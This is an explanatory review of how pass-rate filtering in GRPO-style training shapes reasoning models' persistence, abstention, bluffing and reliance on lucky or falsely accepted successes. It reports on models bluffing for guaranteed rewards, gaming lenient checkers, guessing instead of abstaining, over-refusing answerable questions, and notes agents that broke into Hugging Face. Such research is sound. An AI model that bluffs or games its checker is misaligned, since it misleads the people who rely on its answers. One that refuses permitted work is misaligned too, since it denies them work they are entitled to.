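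Within each bucket, response length needs to be averaged separately for correct and wrong answers, because a change in accuracy alone can shift the overall average. In a test by Fatemi and colleagues, a small model's responses on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens when correct and 11,519 when wrong. If the model's accuracy rose from 80 to 90 percent and both averages stayed the same, the overall average would fall from about 5,100 to 4,300 tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's responses first became shorter under a reward for brevity and then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers became longer.

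When a response is correct, counting the tokens after the answer first appears is also useful. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this count grew as Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GRPO. The model may use those tokens to check the answer, but they can't have helped it find the answer.

The last figure to log is the truncation rate, the share of responses that reach the token limit. Without it, one may not notice that many "hard" problems are ones the model could solve with a higher limit. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cut the share of hard problems from 33.1 to 10.6 percent. Average length is also misleading when many responses reach the limit, because it includes only the tokens generated before each response was cut off.

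## Persisting and giving up on hard problems

Persistence depends on what a model does after an attempt fails, not on the length of its response. A model can use 10,000 tokens on a single slow calculation, or drop five failed approaches in 3,000. There are plausible arguments that filtering makes persistence more likely, and others that it makes it less likely. The effect matters in practice because persistent models may keep working on tasks they can't solve. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face rarely gave up on their security tasks, even ones that no model has ever solved. The report's discussion of their persistence doesn't mention pass-rate filtering.

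### Two opposed predictions

The filter keeps problems that the model sometimes solves, often after a failed first attempt. If continuing after a failure raises the chance of success, training reinforces continuing. The persistence prediction is that the model will then also keep trying on problems it can't solve.

Suppose half the responses to a problem find the right approach quickly and succeed 90 percent of the time, while the other half get stuck. Half of the stuck responses continue and succeed 40 percent of the time, and the other half submit what they have and succeed 10 percent of the time. The decision to continue arises only in stuck responses, so only the difference between 40 and 10 percent affects how training changes it. With groups of eight, Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, multiplied by the share of responses that get stuck, gives 7 × 0.5 × 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.1), or a push of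 about 0.26 toward continuing.

In the same example, long responses as a whole make up a quarter of all responses and succeed 40 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. The formula gives them a push of about −0.31. Both results can hold because the model learns to get stuck less often and to continue when it does get stuck. Average length could therefore fall while persistence grows.

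The early-stopping prediction is based on the very hard problems that the filter drops. Such a problem may require several failed approaches before one works. If no response gets that far within the token limit, all of them are wrong, and training never reinforces continuing through failures to a solution. The model gets little practice at working past the point where it usually succeeds, so it may stop there on harder problems.

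A short token limit makes a model more likely to learn to give up on hard problems and guess. Suppose a response is stuck after 7,000 tokens and the limit is 8,000. Guessing succeeds 10 percent of the time, but continuing succeeds only 2 percent because most such responses run out of tokens. Training then favors guessing, even if continuing to 30,000 tokens would have succeeded 40 percent of the time. The model may still guess early when users give it 30,000 tokens.

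To tell the predictions apart, researchers would need to train copies of one model on prompts from different pass-rate bands, such as 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9, with the same token limit and number of updates. They would then test the copies and the starting model on problems that the starting model never solves, allowing several times as many tokens as in training. They would learn little from turning dynamic sampling on and off, because in the simplest setting it only changes the batch size.

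The researchers could measure how often each model continues after a failed approach, at different points in the response. If the persistence prediction is right, the trained copies will continue more often than the starting model, even well past the length of their successful training responses. If the early-stopping prediction is right, they will start to quit at around that length, with most of their token budget unused. To distinguish giving up from reasonable stopping, the researchers could then make the model continue from the points where it quit.

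### When training rewards another try

*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how models learn to keep trying within a single response. It uses a simplified setting in which each try fails with probability p and the model always recognizes a correct answer. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability p^k. When p is 0.8, the chance of success is 20 percent after one try, 67 percent after five and 89 percent after ten. If the model can't recognize a correct answer, extra tries help little, because it has no basis for choosing which answer to submit.

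Their experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, broadly fit this account. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the model was better at checking equations than at finding them. Raising the response limit during training from 512 to 2,048 tokens produced longer responses and higher accuracy. In multiplication, where the model rarely checked its work, responses stayed well below the limit and accuracy soon stopped improving. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on multiplication examples that included checks, training lengthened its responses and the model made better use of extra tokens.

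Setlur and colleagues also tested an assumption behind the early-stopping prediction, that a model learns only from successful responses. In groups with mixed rewards, GRPO also makes failed responses less likely. They compared normal GRPO with a version that ignores negative advantages, and normal GRPO produced longer responses with more checks. They explain that making short failures less likely shifts probability toward longer responses that include one more check, while training only on successes teaches the model to finish at the length of those successes. A model may therefore learn to continue even if it has seen few long successes.

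However, Setlur and colleagues also report that training on hard problems with a short token limit often discourages exploration, because the model has to answer too early. They therefore change the token limit and the mix of problems together, in stages. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way, with limits of up to 16,000 tokens, kept improving when they allowed 32,000. Several other open models gained almost nothing on AIME 2025 from the same increase.

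These results support the persistence prediction when the model can check its answers and has enough tokens to act on the checks, and the early-stopping prediction when the token limit is too low. They don't isolate the effect of a pass-rate band, because problem difficulty and the token limit changed together.

### Persistence in finished models

Some released models seem to stop early. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing complexity. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles became more complex, up to a point that differed between models. Beyond that point they used fewer, even though they were well below their token limits.

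This fits the early-stopping prediction, but the experiment doesn't show that further work would have had a fair chance of success. Familiarity may also contribute. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that how long a model reasons often depends more on how close a problem is to the training data than on how much computation it requires.

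Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks*, found clearer cases of models giving up. They gave models 176 puzzles in which the player must explain a strange story by questioning a judge for up to 50 rounds. On hard puzzles, some models quit early with phrases such as "I cannot continue", though the researchers don't report how often. They also saw unhelpful persistence, such as one model asking 14 questions in a row about who had taken a character's daughter.

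Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compares people with six open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b. The data cover three tasks:

- H-ARC, which has 400 visual puzzles about patterns in grids
- INTUIT, which has 144 questions about physical and social situations
- Cortes, which has 86 questions about relations, each with two possible answers

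The measure of continued work is time for people and the number of reasoning tokens for models. Hard problems take longer and cause more failures, so a simple comparison of successes and failures would mix difficulty with persistence. Wang avoids this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages, the results are:

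| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27 percent longer | 21 percent shorter |
| INTUIT | 11 percent longer (possibly chance) | 28 percent shorter |
| Cortes | 52 percent longer | 36 percent longer |

On H-ARC and INTUIT, the models' attempts were therefore longest when they failed. Cortes is an exception, but an uncertain one because each model made only five to eight errors there. But when Wang analyzed people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, successful model attempts on Cortes were shorter than failed ones.

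The human average combines people who quit quickly with people who worked hard and still failed. Among failed H-ARC attempts, people made a median of 16 edits to the grid in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. Failed model attempts contained more expressions of doubt on H-ARC, and more repeated wording on Cortes, than successful attempts of similar length.

Longer failures don't prove that the models should have stopped sooner. A model that stops when it finds a correct answer and otherwise keeps trying will have longer failures than successes, even if every extra try was worthwhile. In the example of the stuck responses, the long ones succeeded less often than the rest, even though continuing quadrupled their chance of success. Wang proposes randomly varying a model's token budget on the same problem. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra work is useful on average.

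The data also contain only one answer per model for each problem, so the comparison is between different models' attempts and can't show how one model's successes and failures differ over repeated tries. DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning before its answer, also produced longer outputs when it failed on Cortes, so the pattern isn't unique to reasoning models. More importantly for filtering, Wang compares finished models without varying the problems they trained on, so the results show that long failures are common in reasoning models but not whether a filter caused them.

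### Dropping an approach without dropping the problem

A model can abandon an approach and still persist with the problem. In the counting example, a model that throws away most of its work and starts again with another method is still persisting.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re2*, measured how much a bad start lowers a model's chance of solving a problem. They took wrong responses from two models, kept the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of each, and had the model continue from there. For most of these responses, the chance of success was already substantially lower at the 20 percent mark than when starting from scratch. Continuing was therefore often a poor choice on problems that the model could solve.

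Their method, Re², trains a model to restart in such cases. The prompt allows it to end a response by writing that it would be better to redo the question. For each problem, the researchers sample eight responses, cut each one off at a random point, and generate eight continuations from each cut. The eight continuations from the same cut form a group. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A restart earns the estimated chance of success from starting again, with at most five rounds:

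restart reward = c × (1 − s^5)/(1 − s)

In this formula, c is the share of correct answers and s the share of restarts among continuations from the other seven cuts. If 40 percent of those continuations are correct and 30 percent are restarts, the reward for restarting is about 0.57. Restarting then gives a higher expected reward than continuing only if the current path has less than a 57 percent chance of success.

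Training with Re² raised the share of restarts from 0.5 percent to over 30 percent. Across five models, average scores on five benchmarks were 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO. Part of this gain came from sampling repeatedly from the Re² models during the tests until they gave an answer. When both methods were given the same number of samples and scored on their most common answer, Re² did better with more than 64 samples but could do worse with few.

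On test problems that the original model never solved, the Re² model almost always restarted, while the model trained with *DAPO* often gave wrong answers with unclear or faulty reasoning. During Re² training, groups in which every continuation was wrong gradually became groups in which every continuation was a restart. Both kinds have zero variance, and Wang, Xu and colleagues report that the overall rate of zero-variance groups was about 10 percent higher than with *DAPO*. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the eight continuations in a Re² group share a beginning, and a bad beginning can make all eight fail.

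If a problem is hopeless, c is 0 and a restart earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Training on that problem can't teach the model to prefer restarts, so the preference must come from other problems. This is good evidence that a habit of trying again can carry over to problems the model never solves.

The model may have learned this habit partly from problems it could almost never solve. If one of the 56 continuations from the other cuts is correct, a restart earns a small positive reward. In a group with four restarts and four wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small difference in reward into advantages of +1 for the restarts and −1 for the wrong answers. Re² can therefore strongly reinforce restarting on problems where ordinary GRPO would usually sample only wrong answers.

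Re² doesn't teach the model when to give up on a problem. On a hopeless problem, restarting forever gets the same reward as stopping with a wrong answer, so someone has to cap the number of restarts. Adding an intermediate reward for stopping may not fix this. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that rewarding success most, a fallback second and failure least doesn't reliably teach models to switch to the fallback when success is unlikely.

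### The learned-helplessness analogy

One might expect a model that repeatedly fails a problem to learn that effort is useless. This resembles learned helplessness, a term from experiments with dogs in the 1960s. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its "yoked" partner received the same shocks but could not control them. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to escape avoidable shocks. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked.

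In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) repeated this design with copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different answer words.

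Averaged over the new training, expected reward improved by 4.02 percentage points more for the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers than for their yoked twins. These copies learned faster, but both groups reached about the same level after 16 updates.

To find out whether having control had helped one twin or lacking it had harmed the other, Schulz added reference copies that learned nothing from rewards. In a new set of runs, the copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies, a difference that could be due to chance. Lacking control had therefore done little or no harm, unlike in the experiments with dogs.

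Much of the benefit may have come from practice, because the copies with control gave the rewarded answer nearly every time. Copies that trained on the same answers without the rewards gained 3.35 points over the reference copies. In a second experiment, Schulz trained twin copies on identical answers, and the copies whose rewards depended on those answers still learned a different task faster.

A model with an all-wrong group in GRPO is more like the reference copies than the yoked ones. A yoked copy's answers earned different rewards, so some became more likely and others less, even though the rewards had nothing to do with the answers. An all-wrong group causes no such changes, because its advantages are all zero. The reference copies also had no reward-driven updates, but they kept training on a second game, much as a model keeps learning from other problems while it fails one. Without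 a KL term or another source of updates, the model can't learn from all-wrong groups that effort is useless.

A hopeless problem with an unreliable checker is a closer match to the yoked copies. If the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers at random, about 57 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one apparent success and pass a zero-variance filter, even though the rewards don't depend on what the model did. The filter removes the other groups, which provide no training signal, but the model still trains on noise from the groups that pass. Schulz suggests that noisy rewards could slow a model's later learning compared with reliable ones, but hasn't tested this in ordinary reasoning training.

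The experiment measures how quickly a model learns from further training, which is only weak evidence of persistence, or how long the model will work on a problem after a failed attempt. The models were also small, the games took two or three answers, and training changed only part of each model's weights.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the pass-rate band and measure persistence on harder problems, though several come close. *KARL* reports more giving up after training, but it used the same kind of filter throughout. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) got their model to start learning a task it had never solved by adding easier versions, but they measured success on the task rather than persistence. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) reports that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without such problems in their training data. Detection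 doesn't measure persistence either, because a model that fails to detect an unsolvable problem might work on it until the token limit or quickly give a wrong answer.

The experiment wouldn't require a new training method. Cheng and colleagues already trained on an easy set and a hard set chosen by pass rate, and researchers could test models from similar runs for persistence. The runs would need a token limit that few responses to either set reach, so that models don't learn to stop early because of the limit.

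## Answering, abstaining and bluffing

A model that stops working on a problem must still end its response with either its best guess or "I don't know". The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. A guess that is right one time in a hundred gets an average reward of 0.01, while an abstention gets 0. GRPO therefore trains the model not to abstain on problems it sometimes solves. On problems it never solves, guesses and abstentions both get 0, so a filter can drop these problems without losing any training signal about abstention. If developers reward a wrong answer less than an abstention, these problems can provide that signal.

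### When an answer is worth giving

A common reward of this kind gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a penalty that the developers choose. If the model's answers to a problem are correct with probability p, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 when:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, call this limit Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should decline to decide. Here p is the model's accuracy on the questions it answers. It equals the pass rate only if the model never abstains, because a checker that looks for the reference answer counts every abstention as a failure.

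With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. The table applies it to three prompts. The last column uses the formula for the expected push, for groups of eight in which the model abstains 10 percent of the time:

| Accuracy when answering | Average value of answering | Expected push toward abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | −0.50 |

Only the first prompt trains the model to abstain, and a pass-rate filter removes it. If the effect of training on each prompt carries over fully to the others, the three prompts together push the model slightly toward abstaining (+0.13). Without the first prompt, the total is −0.50, and the model becomes more likely to answer every problem, including those it never solves.

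The loss is smaller if the filter keeps other prompts with pass rates below the threshold. With λ = 4 the threshold is 0.8, so answering the second prompt has an expected reward of −1.5, and training on that prompt also encourages abstention. Even with λ = 1, a pass-rate band from 0.1 to 0.9 keeps some prompts on which abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering.

### Refusal after ordinary training

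Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how abstention changes when developers don't reward it. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains math word problems, and SelfAware contains factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. SUM contains competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrote to have no answer, for example by deleting a necessary fact.

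Refusal rates fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30 percent of the UMWP problems before training and 8 percent afterward. Most of the starting rates appear only in a chart. Averaged over the three sets, they ranged from 0 to about 20 percent, so some could not fall far.

In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer 0. The table gives refusal rates after ordinary training and after training with this mixture, in percent:

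| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

The mixture modestly reduced accuracy on answerable mathematics problems, by 0 to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy further. When half the training set was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 percent.

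The results on SelfAware may not show that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, which is how the researchers interpret them. All 1,032 of the SelfAware questions they used are unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100 percent. They tested answerable questions only in mathematics.

These experiments didn't vary a pass-rate filter. The models lost the habit of refusing while training on the whole collection, so the loss doesn't require a filter. But a filter could easily interfere with restoring the habit by training on unanswerable problems. If the reference answer to an unanswerable problem is "I don't know", its pass rate is the model's refusal rate. A model that refuses such a problem one time in a hundred has an 85 percent chance of never refusing in 16 attempts, in which case the filter would drop the problem as unsolvable.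 Developers who add unanswerable problems should probably exempt them from the lower cut-off.

Keeping unanswerable problems in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model learns from them. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen refusals that the model samples. This may be why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hardly ever refused mathematics problems, learned little when 10 percent of the data was unanswerable and needed 30 percent to reach an average refusal rate of about 90 percent.

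### The checker and the lottery

When the cautious response earns a reward, the outcome depends on how often the alternative succeeds. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a general version of this choice, between a response that always receives a reward b and an attempt that receives r if it succeeds, with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The attempt has the higher average reward when pr/b is above 1.

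In the main experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model reads a list of facts and rules and says whether a given statement follows from them. Answering "derivable" earns a reward of 0.6 even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earns a reward of r only if the model also lists everything that does follow and a program accepts the list. When the statement doesn't follow, "derivable" is therefore a bluff with a guaranteed reward.

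The researchers compared this checker with a lottery that gave the reward r at random, regardless of the list's quality. The lottery gave r as often as the starting model's lists were valid, so at the start of training an attempt received the same average reward from both.

Each reward was used in four training runs with pr/b at 0.95, which slightly favors bluffing. Under the checker, the share of honest verdicts on underivable statements dropped at first, to 6 percent in one run, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. Under the lottery, it ended at 1 percent or less in every run.

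The difference arose because the model improved. The checker rewarded only valid lists, and the model's rate of valid lists rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought pr/b to about 1.06. Skipping the statements it found hard explained only about 1 point of the 12-point gap between the trained model's attempts and the starting model's. Bottman and Oblomkov call the process a race, because attempts must become good enough before bluffs crowd them out. Models lost that race in all three runs on harder statements with pr/b at 0.92, where honest verdicts never got back above 50 percent.

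The same comparison covers abstention if we add λ to every reward. "I don't know" then earns a certain λ, a correct answer earns 1 + λ and a wrong one earns 0, and the condition pr/b > 1 becomes Chow's threshold. Because abstention now earns the certain reward, a collapsed model outputs "I don't know" for questions it could have answered.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose answers to the training problems were correct 70.1 percent of the time. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining are worth the same with a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of this value. Before training, it abstained on 2 percent of the test problems:

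| Penalty λ | Accuracy at which answering pays | Test problems on which the model abstained after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1 and 3 percent (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3 percent |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 6 percent |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 99 percent or more (two runs) |

In the third row, with a penalty of 2.93, the starting model would have earned more reward by always abstaining, but it kept answering. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed 0.75, the point above which answering earned more than abstaining. Accuracy rose similarly with the smallest penalty, where the model rarely abstained, so skipping hard problems doesn't fully explain the rise. With the largest penalty, accuracy reached only about 0.8, short of the 0.9 needed, and the model stopped answering. There was no lottery run for abstention, so the evidence that improvement kept the model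 answering in the third run is less direct than in the logic task.

Under Chow's rule, a model would decide separately for each problem whether to answer. These models did so only weakly and mostly learned a general tendency to answer or to abstain. With a penalty of 2.93, the model abstained on 11 percent of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1 percent of the others. With the largest penalty, it abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts.

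### When a filter changes the average

If the tendency is general, the average accuracy over the training set matters, and a filter changes that average. No experiment has tested this directly, so what follows is inference. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of the three prompts in the first table, and the model abstains equally often on all of them. The filter then determines how large a penalty it takes to tip the model toward abstaining:

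| Accuracies of the prompts kept | Average accuracy | Penalty above which abstaining pays on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 2.33 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a penalty of 1, the full set of prompts favors abstaining. If only the never-solved prompts are dropped, the same penalty favors answering. Dropping only the easy prompts instead favors abstaining much more strongly than the full set does. Developers who set a penalty before filtering should therefore recalculate it for the remaining prompts.

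A filter that runs during training could also hide the model's improvement. In the GSM8K run with a penalty of 2.93, the model escaped because its accuracy on the training problems rose above 0.75. A filter that keeps only pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 replaces problems as the model masters them, so most of the remaining problems could stay below that threshold however much the model improves. Counting abstentions as failures would partly correct this. If a model abstains on 40 percent of its attempts at a prompt and the pass rate is 0.5, it is right on 83 percent of the attempts it answers.

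One of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments resembles an extreme filter. They trained one of their two program-judging models in two separate runs with the same rewards, one on a mixture of correct and buggy programs and the other on buggy programs alone. Before training, the model judged 80 percent of correct programs to be correct. This rose to 97 percent after 100 steps on the mixture, but fell to 0 after 30 steps on buggy programs alone. With no training programs for which "correct" was the right verdict, the model stopped giving it. Removing every prompt for which "I don't know" is the best response might similarly stop a model from abstaining, although the buggy-only result comes from a single run and involves a different kind of verdict.

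Dropping hard prompts can also protect a model from the opposite failure, refusing everything. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model drifts toward this when its average accuracy is below Chow's threshold. The main condition is that its decisions on different problems depend on shared parameters. If it could decide about each problem separately, it would settle close to Chow's rule. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took no more than ten updates for the model to stop answering questions it could still solve. A filter that raises average accuracy above the threshold removes the cause of this collapse, but it also gives the model fewer chances to learn when to abstain.

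The usual safeguards, a KL penalty and dynamic sampling, do little to prevent the collapse in answering. Che and colleagues show that the effect of the KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward answering, weakens along with the effect of the reward as answers become rare. They also calculate that dynamic sampling speeds up the collapse per update and leaves its speed per rollout about the same.

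Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds another distortion. If only one of eight rollouts answers and the other seven abstain, the answering rollout's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for wrong answers. So when answers are this rare, training favors answering whenever accuracy is above 0.5, even if the developers chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 0.82. Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide by the standard deviation in their experiments, so their thresholds may not hold for standard GRPO.

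### Paying for a useful refusal

A more direct remedy is to train on problems that have no answer and pay for recognizing them. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples and then trained it with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30 percent of the questions were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

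| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | (none exists) |
| Other answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without one | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model judged the explanations during training, and a stronger one judged them in the tests. The results on the researchers' own benchmark, in percent, were:

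| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Full training, no penalty for refusing answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

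The last row agrees with what Shi and colleagues found under PPO. Without unanswerable questions, the model learned to answer nearly everything.

The full method taught the model to refuse, but the model also refused a fifth of the answerable questions. Some of these refusals were sensible, because a 3-billion-parameter model can't answer every answerable question, but many were probably on questions it could have solved. The version in the last row answered nearly every question and was right about 68 percent of the time, while the full version was right on 72 percent of the questions it answered. If the full version had refused only questions that the other version got wrong, it would have been right on about 85 percent of those it answered.

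Reinforcement learning may not be needed to teach refusal. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse to act on causal claims that the evidence didn't support. Fine-tuning on examples raised correct refusals from 25 to 100 percent of 40 test items before GRPO began, and the trained model wrongly refused only about 1 percent of sound claims. When Yin scrambled the pairs of claims and answers in the training data, the model refused 91 percent of sound claims, so mislabeled problems could harm training. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems by hand and found that about 13 percent were faulty, for example because they still had an answer.

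### Which groups the filter keeps

Suppose a reward gives 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and a group of eight responses contains three abstentions and five wrong answers. GRPO would give each abstention an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77, which encourages the model to abstain on a problem that is too hard, as the developers want. A filter that counts correct answers would discard the group because it has none, while a filter that compares the responses' total rewards would keep it.

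Filtering on correctness is therefore biased against abstaining. It keeps every group that contains only abstentions and correct answers, where GRPO discourages abstaining, and discards every group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers, where GRPO encourages it. Some training signal for abstaining remains in groups that contain all three outcomes, but these are rare on the hardest problems. For example, if a model abstains 40 percent of the time and only 5 percent of its answers are correct, 78 percent of its groups contain no correct answer.

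The loss would be greatest for a reward that adapts to difficulty. *TIAR* (2026) considers paying 1 − 2p for an abstention, where p is the pass rate in the sampled group. An abstention is then worth most, a full point, when the group has no successes, and a filter on correctness discards exactly those groups. (Putting this payment into the reward also shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, and accuracy was 0.76 percent lower than with a fixed payment of 0.)

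Filtering on total reward instead is also risky if the reward includes a length penalty, as in the earlier example of four wrong answers. The open-source training library verl lets developers filter on either correctness or total reward. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, compared the two on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a reward that included a length penalty. The model started at about 71.5 percent accuracy. After 40 steps, accuracy averaged 75.4 percent with the correctness filter and 4.0 percent with the total-reward filter, over four runs each. With the total-reward filter, the model learned to write very short wrong answers. In a single run without division by the standard deviation, that filter did not cause a collapse, and accuracy ended at 74.7 percent.

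Yu recommends filtering only on the task outcome, not on other parts of the reward. When abstaining earns a reward, the task has three outcomes: correct, abstained and wrong. A filter could keep any group that contains at least two of them. It would keep the group of three abstentions and five wrong answers, and discard a group of eight wrong answers that differ only in length.

Even this rule depends on how the reward scores abstention. *Abstain-R1* gives −1 for refusing an answerable question and 0 for a wrong answer, so when an answerable question is too hard for the model, a wrong guess earns more than an honest "I don't know". In a group of three refusals and five wrong answers, GRPO would reinforce the guesses. With that reward, filtering on correctness protects honesty because it discards the group before the model can learn from it.

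## Shortcuts learned from rare successes

A filter that counts correct answers keeps a group if even one response passes the checker. If the other 15 responses in a group of 16 fail, that single success determines what the model learns from the problem. GRPO reinforces it in the same way whether it is a sound solution, a lucky guess, or a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

### The weight of a lone success

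In a group of 16 with one success, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. With eight successes, each success gets only +1.

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, notes that the advantage of a rare success grows as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of successes in the group. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, and a lone success in a group of 128 gets about +11.3. Beliaev therefore subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A lone success in a group of 16 then counts about 1.9 times as much as each success in a group of 16 with eight successes, instead of 3.9 times.

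Rare successes are also more likely to be false. Suppose a checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers. On a problem the model solves correctly half the time, about one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. On a problem it solves correctly 1 percent of the time, about half the accepted answers are wrong. On a problem it can't solve, all of them are wrong.

Over many groups, training on a problem favors guessing only if guesses succeed more often than worked solutions, according to Bottman and Oblomkov's formula. Suppose a model guesses in 20 percent of its responses and 5 percent of its guesses are right. On a medium problem, where worked solutions succeed half the time, the expected push toward guessing in groups of 16 is 15 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.5), or about −1.1. On a hard problem, where worked solutions succeed 1 percent of the time, the expected push is about +0.1.

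So one medium problem outweighs about 11 hard ones, if the habit carries over fully between them. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the push more on hard problems than on medium ones, so one medium problem outweighs only about six hard ones. A training set with few medium problems could therefore teach the model to guess.

### Training on one level of difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) compares training on problems of different difficulty. The researchers had each model attempt the problems in the MATH training set eight times. They called a problem easy if all eight attempts were right, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then trained on one level at a time, using GRPO in groups of eight with division by the standard deviation. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

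| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

Training on only the hard problems barely raised the two Qwen models' scores, while training on the full set raised them by 7 and 11 points. The DeepSeek model did not improve with any of the sets, so only the Qwen models show this pattern.

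The researchers also report that easy and medium problems together beat the full set with both Qwen models, and conclude that very hard problems dilute the training signal. However, the paper defines the medium level once without the easy problems and once with them, so the row for medium problems may already be this combination. Its lead over the full set is also small, at 0.5 and 1.0 points. Each model solved one more AIME problem, which alone adds 0.7 points to the average.

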